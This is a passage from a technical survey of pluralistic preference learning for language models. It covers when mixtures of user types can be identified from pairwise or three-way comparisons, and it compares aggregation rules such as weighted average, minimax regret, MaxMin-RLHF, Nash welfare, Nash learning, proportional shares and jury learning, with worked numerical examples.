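where $c_d$ is a known constant that depends on the number of features. The average user is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. To estimate it within an error of $\varepsilon$, developers need a number of people that grows in proportion to the number of features and to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

This seems to conflict with a result in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, who show that Bradley-Terry choices between two responses do not determine the average reward gap. In the chatbot example, the 80/20 users have an average gap of 1.2 in favour of detail, but a single type with a gap of 0.99 would produce the same 73%. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every user's weights the same length and assuming that developers can ask about every direction. Equal lengths also settle a question of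 fairness, since strong feelings cannot make one user's preferences count for more than another's.

### Why a mixture of two types can still be identifiable

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove a result that looks like the opposite of the one above. If two Bradley-Terry types choose between items on a fixed list of at least five, single anonymous comparisons determine both types' scores and their shares of the population. The exceptions have measure zero, so scores drawn at random would almost never be among them.

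The list needs five items because a shorter one gives fewer equations than unknowns. For $n$ items, each of the two types has $n-1$ free scores, and the mixture weight adds one more unknown, for a total of $2n-1$. Each pair of items provides one probability, which gives $n(n-1)/2$ equations. Four items give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, and five items give 10 equations for 9. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that checking one suitable example is enough, and then checked one with software. If people choose among three items at a time, a list of four is enough.

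Opposite types are in the exceptional set, whatever their sizes. For example, the 80/20 mixture gives the same pairwise probabilities as a mixture of 60% who want detail and 40% who are indifferent, and both are valid mixtures of two types. The two theorems are consistent because single comparisons fail to identify types whose weights are exactly opposed, and two types picked at random are almost never exact opposites.

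This offers limited reassurance because the exception is the normal case. A population spread across a continuous preference space usually contains some people with opposite weights. Nearly opposite types are identifiable in principle, but their choices differ so little from those of a population with indifferent users that telling the two apart could take an enormous number of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues set such statistical difficulties aside, and their theorem covers only two types. Developers also can't test every pair of a chatbot's responses, because there is no fixed list of them.

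### Adding a third option

Asking each person to choose the best of three responses breaks the symmetry. The table shows this for the detailed, short and one-line answers, with a reward gap of 2 between neighbouring answers as before. An indifferent user picks each answer a third of the time. The first two populations agree on every two-way comparison, and so do the last two.

| Population | Pick detailed | Pick short | Pick one line |
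|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite types, half each | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Two opposite types, 80% and 20% | 69.7% | 11.7% | 18.6% |
| 60% want detail, 40% indifferent | 65.3% | 20.4% | 14.3% |

How often users choose the short answer helps distinguish a mix of the two types from a group of indifferent users. Neither type likes the short answer best, so users of either type rarely choose it when both extremes are available, but indifferent users choose it as often as any other answer.

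Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem by the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari. Under this theorem, one choice per person among three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights in a linear model with logit noise, given unlimited people and three further conditions. First, the distribution's moments must not grow too quickly, which holds for most common distributions. Second, the responses' features must vary freely around zero, so that no two features always move together. Third, users' weights must be independent of the features of the responses they see. A chatbot that already personalises its answers would violate the third condition, because it chooses responses to suit each user.

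In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without using types or features. They assume that people's utilities for $n$ items follow a joint normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariances show, for example, whether people who like one answer tend to like another, which a developer needs to know to predict a person's next choice from earlier ones. The paper proves that for any $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, infinitely many other combinations of mean and covariance matrix give the same probabilities for choices between two items. If all the means are zero, people split evenly between any two items, whatever the covariances are.

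Best-of-three choices identify both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, up to shifts and rescalings that never affect a choice. The proof begins by turning choices into rankings:

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is best of the three}).$$

If $j$ beats $k$ but is not the best of the three, then $i$ must be the best, so the order is $i$, $j$, $k$. The probabilities of the six possible orders determine the distribution for three items, and overlapping triples link all the items. The negative result for two-way choices also means that distributional preference learning could not have learned correlations from its training data, even if its formula had allowed for them.

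### Asking the same person twice

One choice per person can't show that preferences last, no matter how many options people choose from. If people changed type at random each day, their single answers would look the same as those from a population with fixed types. In the three-option theorems, the answers imply lasting differences because the theorems assume a particular form for the random noise.

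Two comparisons from the same person test this directly. Suppose each person chooses between a detailed and a short answer to each of two prompts. The table shows how often a person picks the same style both times in three populations that all prefer the detailed answer 73% of the time.

| Population | Same style both times |
|---|---|
| 80% want detail, 20% want short answers | 79% |
| 60% want detail, 40% are indifferent | 67% |
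| Everyone wants detail but clicks at random 40% of the time | 60% |

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of users. One comparison per person determines the odd moments of the distribution, such as the mean. The even moments, beginning with the variance, are averages of products of two odd terms, which two answers from the same person provide. Ge and colleagues assume in their main proofs that people never make mistakes, but they also extend the results for two or more comparisons to Bradley-Terry noise.

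Recovering types could require an impractical number of people. A mean and a variance can't distinguish two sharp camps from a smooth spread, so finding types requires higher moments, such as the fourth. If each person answers four questions, the number of people that Ge and colleagues prove sufficient grows with the square of the number of features $d$. If each person answers two, it grows as $(d+1)^{14}$. For 100 features, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 people with four questions each and about $10^{28}$ with two. These are upper bounds, and better methods might need far fewer people. Still, they suggest that asking each person a few more questions can greatly reduce the number of people needed.

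Developers could also ask people how strongly they prefer a response. In the model of Ge and colleagues, one question per person identifies the distribution if people say whether the strength of their preference exceeds a fixed threshold. This works for almost any threshold, but Ge and colleagues leave open how many people it would take. Developers would also have to control both the size and the direction of the difference between the two responses.

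All these results assume that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any desired way. Responses sampled from one language model are often paraphrases of each other, so a dataset may contain hardly any pairs that would reveal a given disagreement.

With enough varied comparisons, developers can also estimate each person's weights separately. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the logarithm of the odds of a choice equals $b^\top d$, so comparisons that cover every feature give a set of linear equations with one solution for $b$. But this takes as many varied comparisons as there are features, which may number in the thousands, and the odds for each comparison must be known. Methods such as LoRe therefore fit only a few numbers per person.

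### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether a third option helps in a case designed to make two-way choices fail. They used 990 phrases describing personality traits, such as "act wild and crazy", and simulated users who picked the phrase that suited them best. Of these users, 30% had personality P1 (open to experience, extraverted and emotionally stable), 30% had its exact opposite, P2, and 40% had P3 (conscientious and agreeable). Each user made exactly one choice.

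The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, using its best policy for each personality. The last column is the average accuracy, weighted by group size.

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True personality labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 | 58.0 |
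| K-means, then DPO, three-way choices | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| K-means, then DPO, two-way choices | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 56.1 |
| One DPO policy | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 | 58.0 |

The results for two-way choices match the theory's predictions. The preferences of personalities P1 and P2 cancel out, so the data look as if 40% of users had personality P3 and the rest chose at random. A single DPO policy therefore learns P3's tastes and does little better than chance for the other two. Using EM-DPO to look for types does not improve on that policy overall.

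With three-way choices, EM-DPO gains 6.9 points for P1 and 3.4 for P2 but loses 1.7 for P3. Chidambaram and colleagues write that this combination performs best on both accuracy and reward margins. That is true of its average accuracy but not of P3. Some of the gain may arise because a choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two. K-means also improves by about one point, although it clusters users by the text they chose and does not use the theorem.

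Even so, three-way EM-DPO remains 14 points below the policies trained with true labels. Having to infer the types explains only part of the gap, because those policies also had a large amount of data. But the gap shows that identifiability guarantees little in practice. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, whereas EM has limited data and may stop at a poor solution.

### How varied the users must be

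Methods that share a few reward functions between users must also learn those functions from the users they happen to have. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026), each user $u$ has weights $\lambda_u$ on a shared list of features, and the algorithm has to learn both the weights and the features. Regret here is the reward that users lose while the algorithm still recommends the wrong responses.

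The condition concerns candidate models that have almost the right weights for every user but the wrong features, so that they recommend wrong responses. Let $g(x,y)$ be the error in such a model's features, and let $G = \mathbb{E}_u[\lambda_u \lambda_u^\top]$, which summarises what users care about. User diversity holds if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x,y)^\top G\, g(x,y)\big]$$

stays above some positive number for all such models. In other words, every error that matters must be visible in some user's choices. It is enough for the users' weights to span all the features. If nobody in the data cares about humour, their choices reveal nothing about which responses are funny.

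Kang proves that when the user diversity condition holds, a simple algorithm that always acts on its current best estimate has bounded total regret, however long it runs. Without it, the regret of every algorithm in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kang therefore calls user diversity necessary and sufficient for efficient learning.

The claim that diversity is necessary is weaker than it looks, because the theorem's other assumptions already guarantee diversity. Those assumptions require every user's best response to beat the runner-up by a fixed margin, and the set of possible models to be compact, which rules out infinite sequences of models with no convergent subsequence. If diversity failed, some models with nearly correct weights would have feature errors that barely affected any user's predicted rewards. Errors smaller than the margin can't change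 anyone's best response. These models would therefore still recommend the right responses, so the lower bound applies to no actual case. Kang's theorem for a fixed dataset also reaches the fast rate without assuming diversity.

The theorem covers only a fixed set of known users who keep returning, and diversity still matters for people who were not in the data. Kang's main simulation has ten such returning users and 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. Regret levels off within the first half of the run, but no real user will answer thousands of questions. The simulated population was also diverse, so the experiment does not show what happens without diversity.

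### Whether the types are real

Even ideal data might show only that people differ in lasting ways, without the differences falling into types. Orlikowski and colleagues' results are evidence of lasting differences between annotators, but they don't show whether those differences form clusters. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but defend types as an approximation that is easier to interpret and needs less data.

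PRISM is of limited help because its users mostly judge different responses, which leaves few questions on which to compare them directly. Users also choose their own topics, which breaks the assumption that prompts are independent of tastes, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that their ratings are often inconsistent. The tiny gain from personalisation that Cai and colleagues measured on PRISM therefore doesn't show how much its users differ. Measuring that would require a dataset in which many people judge the same varied pairs and judge some pairs twice.

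Researchers can also read the same disagreement as error. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that there is one correct preference behind every label and that annotators report it with varying reliability. They cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Their method uses EM, but what it infers is whether each label is correct. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability $p$, and the annotator's reliability is $\eta$, the label is correct with probability

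$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

The label then counts with weight $w$ as a vote for the chosen response and with weight $1-w$ as a vote for the rejected one. Each annotator's new reliability is the average of $w$ over their labels.

In the 80/20 example, this procedure reverses the minority's votes. Suppose the model has learned the majority's taste, and an annotator who prefers short answers starts with a reliability of 0.5. The reliability falls to 0.21 after one update and 0.11 after two, and it continues towards zero. At 0.21, each of this annotator's votes for a short answer already counts 97% as a vote for the detailed one. Modelling an annotator as having zero reliability is mathematically identical to modelling them as an opposite type.

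The estimated reliabilities could nevertheless help developers find minorities. Someone who clicks carelessly agrees with the model about half the time, which gives a reliability near 0.5. A value well below that requires consistent disagreement, which may come from a different taste, a misread instruction or deliberate sabotage. Cao and colleagues report that their method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test of chatbot answers, by up to 7 percentage points. Because that test judges all responses by the same criteria, it can't show whether the method made responses worse for a minority.

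Both readings assume that people know what they want before anyone asks. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, question this, citing psychological research in which people form preferences about unfamiliar matters while thinking about them. Their system asks a user to comment on a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider, and the user responds. The system next asks about the cases where it is least certain. Finally, a language model given the whole conversation judges new behaviour on the user's behalf.

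Blair and colleagues tested the system with 21 people who judged whether a simulated apple picker behaved respectfully, and with nine who decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Everyone in each study labelled the same 50 scenarios, and the researchers report wide differences between participants. The system's predictions were 9% to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective dialogue.

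The participants labelled the scenarios only after the dialogue, so the study can't show whether reflection changed their preferences or merely helped the system understand them. The system's suggestions may also have influenced what they said next. If reflection does change preferences, types fitted to quick clicks describe first impressions, and the same people could fall into different types after some thought. More quick comparisons would only measure those first impressions more precisely.

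## Combining types into one policy

Even after fitting preference types, developers may have to give everyone the same policy. A new user has not yet made choices that reveal their type, an answer on a public web page has many readers, and a separate policy for each type takes memory and computation. A shared policy needs an aggregation rule to combine the types' rewards into one objective, and sensible rules can lead to completely different policies.

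### Three rules, three answers

Suppose the chatbot's two types value three responses as shown below. The last three columns give the average reward weighted by group size, the larger of the two types' regrets, and the reward of the worse-off type. A type's regret is its reward for its favourite response minus its reward for the response in that row.

| Response | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Weighted average | Largest regret | Lowest reward |
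|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| b | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The weighted average picks a. Minimising the largest regret picks b, because neither group's regret exceeds 3 under b, while the minority's regret is 4 under a and the majority's is 6 under c. The worst-off rule (max-min) picks c.

Now multiply the minority's rewards by ten.

| Response | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Weighted average | Largest regret | Lowest reward |
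|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| b | 7 | 20 | 9.6 | 20 | 7 |
| c | 4 | 40 | 11.2 | 6 | 4 |

The picks become c, c and b, although nobody's ranking of the responses has changed. All three rules assume that a point of reward means the same for both types. This is a moral assumption about how much each group gains or loses, and also a statistical one, because the rewards come from a model of how people choose.

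### Where the scale comes from

In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap is the logarithm of the odds of a choice. This fixes the size of a unit by assuming that everybody's choices are equally noisy. Suppose instead that type $k$ has its own consistency $\eta_k$:

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\eta_k\,[r_k(y_1) - r_k(y_2)]\big).$$

Comparisons then identify only the product of $\eta_k$ and the reward gap. If one type picks its favoured response 99% of the time and another 75% of the time, the fitted gaps are 4.6 and 1.1. The first type would count for about four times as much in an average, but its members may just answer more carefully rather than have stronger preferences. Imai and colleagues point out that alignment datasets do not record the strength of preferences directly.

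Bad clustering also shrinks a type's rewards. If EM puts two equal-sized subgroups with true reward gaps of 4 and 0 into one type, the type as a whole picks the favoured response 74% of the time. That gives a fitted gap of 1.05, about half the true average of 2, so people whom the algorithm lumps together lose influence.

Developers can impose a scale instead. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) normalise each response's reward against the past rewards of the same preference group, and report faster training and higher rewards than with the standard method. If we rescale each type's rewards in the example to run from 0 to 1, the average picks a and the other two rules pick b, whatever the original units. But this assumes that both types have the same amount at stake. In the college admissions case,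 it would treat well-off students' mild annoyance at reading about the Pell Grant as equal to poorer students' loss of the money.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers a different kind of feedback, in which annotators divide a total probability of 1 among the candidate answers, so everyone has the same amount to distribute. This common scale is also a convention, and annotators may still misreport what they want.

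### Nash welfare and the zero point

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the types' rewards instead of adding them. With each reward raised to the power of the type's mixture weight, the example gives

$$10^{0.8} \cdot 0^{0.2} = 0, \qquad 7^{0.8} \cdot 2^{0.2} \approx 5.4, \qquad 4^{0.8} \cdot 4^{0.2} = 4,$$

so the rule picks b. Multiplying the minority's rewards by ten multiplies all three results by $10^{0.2}$ and leaves the order as it was. Nash welfare also favours even outcomes. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a reward of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare prefers the first response.

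It does depend on where zero lies. If we add 1 to all the minority's rewards, the three results become 6.3, 5.9 and 4.2, and the rule picks a. Comparisons can't determine such a constant. The worst-off rule has the same problem, because adding 10 to the minority's rewards makes it pick a. The average and the regret rule are unaffected, since a constant raises all of a type's rewards equally. Developers could set each type's zero at its reward under the starting model, but the outcome would then depend on that model.

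Shirali and colleagues use this to argue for the average. They consider rules that compute a response's score from the types' rewards for that response, and require the ranking to be the same for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. They prove that, under weak conditions, only affine rules (a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant) meet this requirement. This excludes Nash welfare and the worst-off rule. It does not exclude minimising regret, because that rule also uses each type's reward for its favourite response. They take the noise model as given, so their argument settles the problem of the zero but not that of scale.

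### Training for the worst-off type

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues apply the worst-off rule to a language model. After fitting a reward model for each type, they look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The training loop has three steps.

1. Estimate the average reward that each type gets from the current policy.
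2. Find the type with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to raise that type's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 1.

The update uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. As one type's reward rises, another may become the lowest, and training then switches to that type. The published pseudocode compares the averages directly, without first putting the reward models on a common scale or giving them a common zero. A type could therefore look worst off only because of the arbitrary constant in its reward model.

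In the film-review experiment, the policy trained this way wrote reviews that were both positive and short, whereas the single-reward policy's reviews were positive but not short. The two groups' preferences did not conflict, so the experiment tested only whether the method would detect the minority's preference.

The larger experiments used groups with opposite wishes. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's standard, preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's (Tulu2-7B). The second group in each pair is the minority in the 10:1 column.

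| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary / PhD level | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with a single reward trained at 10:1, the minority gains between 10 and 15 points and the majority loses nothing. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting their two reward models to groups of equal size, so this comparison mixes the effect of the rule with that of more minority data. The single reward trained on equal groups is a fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the second group gains 8 points in the first pair and only 2 or 3 in the others, which is little given the uncertainty of about 7 points in each figure.

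*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tested a related method in a controlled experiment and similarly found that optimising rewards separately for each kind of preference narrowed the gaps between groups.

### Merging policies by regret

To merge the policies that EM-DPO produces, one policy $\pi_k$ for each type, Chidambaram and colleagues use DPO's implicit reward. The regret of type $k$ under a shared policy $\pi$ is

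$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. They look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest, again with a KL penalty. Negative regrets count as zero. These can occur because the penalty keeps each type's own policy from pursuing its reward as far as it could.

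Minimising this directly would require generating text from the shared policy throughout training while keeping all the type policies in memory. Their less demanding method starts with equal weights on the types. It runs DPO on a few batches, weighting each user's comparisons by the user's responsibilities and the current type weights. Then it computes each type's regret $R_k$, sets the type's new weight in proportion to $\exp(c R_k)$, where $c$ is a step size, and repeats. Types with higher regret therefore count more in the next round.

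Another version trains no new policy and only sets how often each type's existing policy is used. In the three-response example, suppose the majority's policy always gives a and the minority's always gives c. Using the majority's policy 60% of the time and the minority's 40% gives both types a regret of 2.4, which is lower than the majority's regret of 3 when everyone gets b. If the minority's rewards are multiplied by ten, equalizing the two regrets requires giving c 87% of the time.

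The table shows the largest regret of any type in the two datasets described earlier, the opinion polls and the personality phrases.

| Method | Opinion polls | Personality phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-based merging | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One ordinary DPO policy | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Type policies, chosen at random | 3.54 | 6.26 |

On the polls, merging nearly halves the largest regret compared with ordinary DPO. On the personality data, it reduces the largest regret by only 17%, and another type's regret rises from 1.46 to 1.74. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the regrets on the personality data as almost halved, but this is true only relative to random choice.

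These regrets are calculated for the types that EM inferred. On the personality data, EM-DPO's policies predicted only about 60% of choices. A low regret for a badly inferred type may not help real users much. The scale problem also affects these regrets, because a policy that moved further from the starting model during training has larger implicit rewards, and so larger possible regrets.

### Learning the average without reward models

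DPO trains a policy directly for a single reward, but Shirali and colleagues show that no method can do the same for the average reward when comparisons are anonymous. With two comparisons from each annotator, developers can estimate how much the reward gaps vary between people and use the estimate to correct the DPO loss, but the result is still an approximation.

They then ask what would be possible if a representative of every type labelled every pair. Let $\Delta_k$ be the reward gap for type $k$. If there are $K$ equally common types, the odds that all of them choose $y_1$ and not all of them $y_2$ are

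$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)} = \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k\Big).$$

The unanimous choices therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model whose gap is $K$ times the average gap. Running DPO on only the unanimous pairs, with the loss adjusted for the factor $K$, is consistent, meaning it converges to the best policy for the average reward as the data grow without limit.

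Suppose the 80/20 chatbot users are five types of equal size, four with a gap of 2 in favour of the detailed answer and one with a gap of 2 against it. All five agree on only 7% of comparisons, so the method discards 93% of the labels. In the comparisons where they agree, they choose the detailed answer with odds of $e^6$, or about 400 to 1. Dividing the exponent by five gives 1.2, the correct average gap, whereas a single reward fitted to the pooled choices gives 0.99.

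Shirali and colleagues study losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give them. They prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss of this kind ignores the pairs on which types disagree. Developers must therefore give up consistency, discard most of their data, or stop training the policy directly. The researchers suggest the third option. They fit a reward model for each type, average the rewards, relabel the comparisons with the average, and run ordinary DPO on the new labels. This uses all the data but requires training and storing a model for each type.

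In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated annotator types who cared about length, the unanimous-pairs loss raised the policies' agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the test hid how much data the loss needs, because the simulation kept drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, and real annotators would not keep relabeling that way.

### Distortion and Nash learning

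The rules so far need types, or at least a record of who chose what. Developers with only anonymous comparisons can still assess how badly a method might do. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this by the method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward of the learned policy. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, users get a third of the average reward they could have had.

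They assume that each user's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that all users share the same consistency $\eta$, so that a user picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)])$. A small example shows why losses are unavoidable. Let $\eta = 20$ and suppose there are a hundred responses, one of them special. About 9% of users value the special response at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 91% value it at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The 9% always choose the special response, and the 91% choose it 45% of the time because they barely care, so it ties with every other response. The comparisons therefore can't identify it, although its average reward is ten times that of any other response. A rule that picks at random will find it once in a hundred attempts.

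The factor of ten here is $\eta/2$, and Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule using one comparison per annotator can guarantee a distortion below about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about $\eta$, and Halpern and colleagues give an upper bound that grows as $\eta^2$. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$ or have no limit, depending on how developers sample the pairs. Consistent users make matters worse because how often people choose against their preference is the only sign of how much they care, and very consistent choices remove that sign.

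Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible bound. (It shares only its name with Nash welfare.) The method skips the reward model and sets up a game between two policies, in which a policy's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its response to the other's:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In practice, developers train a policy against earlier versions of itself. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the solution always gives that response; otherwise it randomises. For example, if three equal groups rank the responses a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one, and the solution gives each response a third of the time. Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery and have known about it since the 1960s.

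The bound follows from one property of the solution, which is that no response beats it more than half the time. Let $s$ be a random user's reward for the response with the highest average, and $t$ the same user's reward for a response drawn from the Nash policy. Then $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\eta(s-t))] \le \tfrac12$. From the shape of the logistic curve,

$$\sigma\big(\eta(s-t)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\ge\; \big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12\big)\,s - \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,t$$

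for all rewards between 0 and 1. Averaging both sides over users and responses gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{4\,\big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12\big)},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$. The Borda winner, which RLHF picks, lacks this property. It does well against a randomly drawn candidate but may lose to the best response.

According to Gölz and colleagues, the guarantee for Nash learning still holds with a KL penalty if the policy is compared only with others that stay equally close to the starting model. The guarantee limits the average user's loss in the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. It does not protect minorities. In the three-response example, a beats both b and c by majority vote, so Nash learning always gives a and the minority gets nothing.

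### Proportional shares

Kim, Zhang and colleagues object to this winner-takes-all behaviour in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). Without a penalty, Nash learning, like RLHF, always gives the response that the majority prefers out of two, even if that majority is only 50.1%, so a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the policy. Kim, Zhang and colleagues want the probability of a response to be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best.

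The obvious way to combine types into one policy is to pick a person at random and give that person's favourite response, but pairwise comparisons do not contain enough information to do this. If half the population ranks three responses a-b-c and the other half ranks them c-b-a, every comparison is evenly split, and the policy would give a or c with equal probability. Every comparison is also evenly split if half rank them b-a-c and half c-a-b, but the policy would then give b or c.

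Comparisons do set an upper limit. People whose favourite is $y_i$ choose it against every alternative, so their share cannot exceed its worst result:

$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

The policy makes each response's probability proportional to its limit. In the three-response example, if people choose without error, the limits are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the policy gives response *a* two thirds of the time and responses *b* and *c* one sixth of the time each. Response *b* gets a share even though it is nobody's favourite, because the comparisons would look the same if 20% of people liked it best. The majority's average reward is 8.5 and the minority's is 1.0. These figures don't depend on the scale of anyone's rewards.

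Kim and colleagues assume that each person has a strict ranking and reports it correctly. With Bradley-Terry noise, careless choices count as support, so the chatbot's users would get detailed answers 73% of the time instead of 80%. The method guarantees every response at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its fair share, a fraction that developers can compute from the data, and it limits what a group can gain by misreporting. With $M$ responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than $2/M$ of the fair share for every population. A policy cannot both be proportional and always choose a response that beats all others by majority vote, so the researchers add a parameter that moves the policy gradually from one aim towards the other.

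One test of the proportional policy used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning beat a random recommendation about 77% to 78% of the time but never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional policy won 60% of the time and gave every film at least 49% of its fair share. The effect was weaker with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and more ordinary prompts. For groups that wanted different levels of expertise, the smallest fraction of a fair share rose only from 13% with DPO to 14%. For groups that differed in style, it rose from 38% to 50%, and the win rate fell by less than one point.

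Like distributional pluralism, proportional randomising serves individuals poorly because it ignores who is asking.

### Tiny and extreme types

The worst-off rule does not depend on how many people belong to each type. The table shows the share of conversations in which each rule would give c if the policy could choose only between a and c in the original example and the minority shrank from 20% of users to 0.1%.

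| Rule | Minority of 20% | Minority of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional shares | 20% | 0.1% |
| Weighted Nash welfare | 33% | 0.17% |
| Smallest largest regret | 40% | 40% |
| Worst-off type | 100% | 100% |

The worst-off rule lowers 999 people from 10 to 4 each to raise one person from 0 to 4. The regret rule is less drastic, but it also ignores how many people each type contains. In practice, the tiny type may not exist, since EM can produce a rare type made up mostly of other people's mistakes.

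An extreme type can also take control by having low rewards for every response. Suppose some users dislike everything the chatbot writes, with rewards between -100 and -99. They are always the worst off, so MaxMin-RLHF would train on their reward in every round for a gain of at most 1. The regret rule avoids this because it measures how far each type falls below its own best possible reward, which is never more than 1 for these users. However, it is vulnerable to types with very large reward gaps between responses, which may reflect strong needs, very consistent clicking or exaggeration.

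The argument for the worst-off rule is that a permanent minority loses every conflict if the larger group always prevails. Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from egalitarian social choice theory, where ignoring group size is deliberate. The argument is persuasive when the minority could lose something important, such as financial aid, but much less so when the dispute is about the length of an answer. A developer could restrict the rule to types that exceed a minimum size and reappear in new data, but would have to justify the cut-off.

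Shirali and colleagues favour the average, but they accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight and call the choice of rule a social and policy question. Unequal weights at least make that judgement visible. In the original example, a weighted average picks c only if the minority's total weight exceeds 60%, which means each of its members counts for more than six members of the majority. No choice of weights makes b the sole winner, because its rewards lie exactly halfway between those of a and c. A developer who wants b as a compromise needs a rule other than a weighted average.

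## Keeping a committee of rewards or policies

Each aggregation rule in the previous section produces a single policy for everybody. Developers can instead keep several reward models or policies as a committee. They then have to choose which ones to include, how many to keep and, later, how to use them when a user asks a question.

### Jury learning

An early version of the idea comes from content moderation. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers of a classifier for toxic comments should state whose judgement it follows. A developer describes who should fill the twelve seats on a jury, for example six women and six men. The system then takes four steps.

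1. It draws annotators at random from the dataset to fill the seats.
2. It predicts how each of them would rate the comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4.
3. It averages the twelve predictions.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and returns the median result.

No juror reads the comment. The share of juries that reach the opposite verdict shows how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury. The system can also find the smallest change in seat allocation that would reverse the verdict, and developers can vary the allocation by topic.

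The predictions come from a network that combines the comment's text with a vector for the annotator and vectors for the annotator's demographic groups. Gordon and colleagues trained it on ratings by 17,280 people, most of whom had rated about 20 comments each. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version whose only information about the annotators was their groups was off by 0.81. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics capture only a small part of how people differ. The standard classifier did worst for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the full network.

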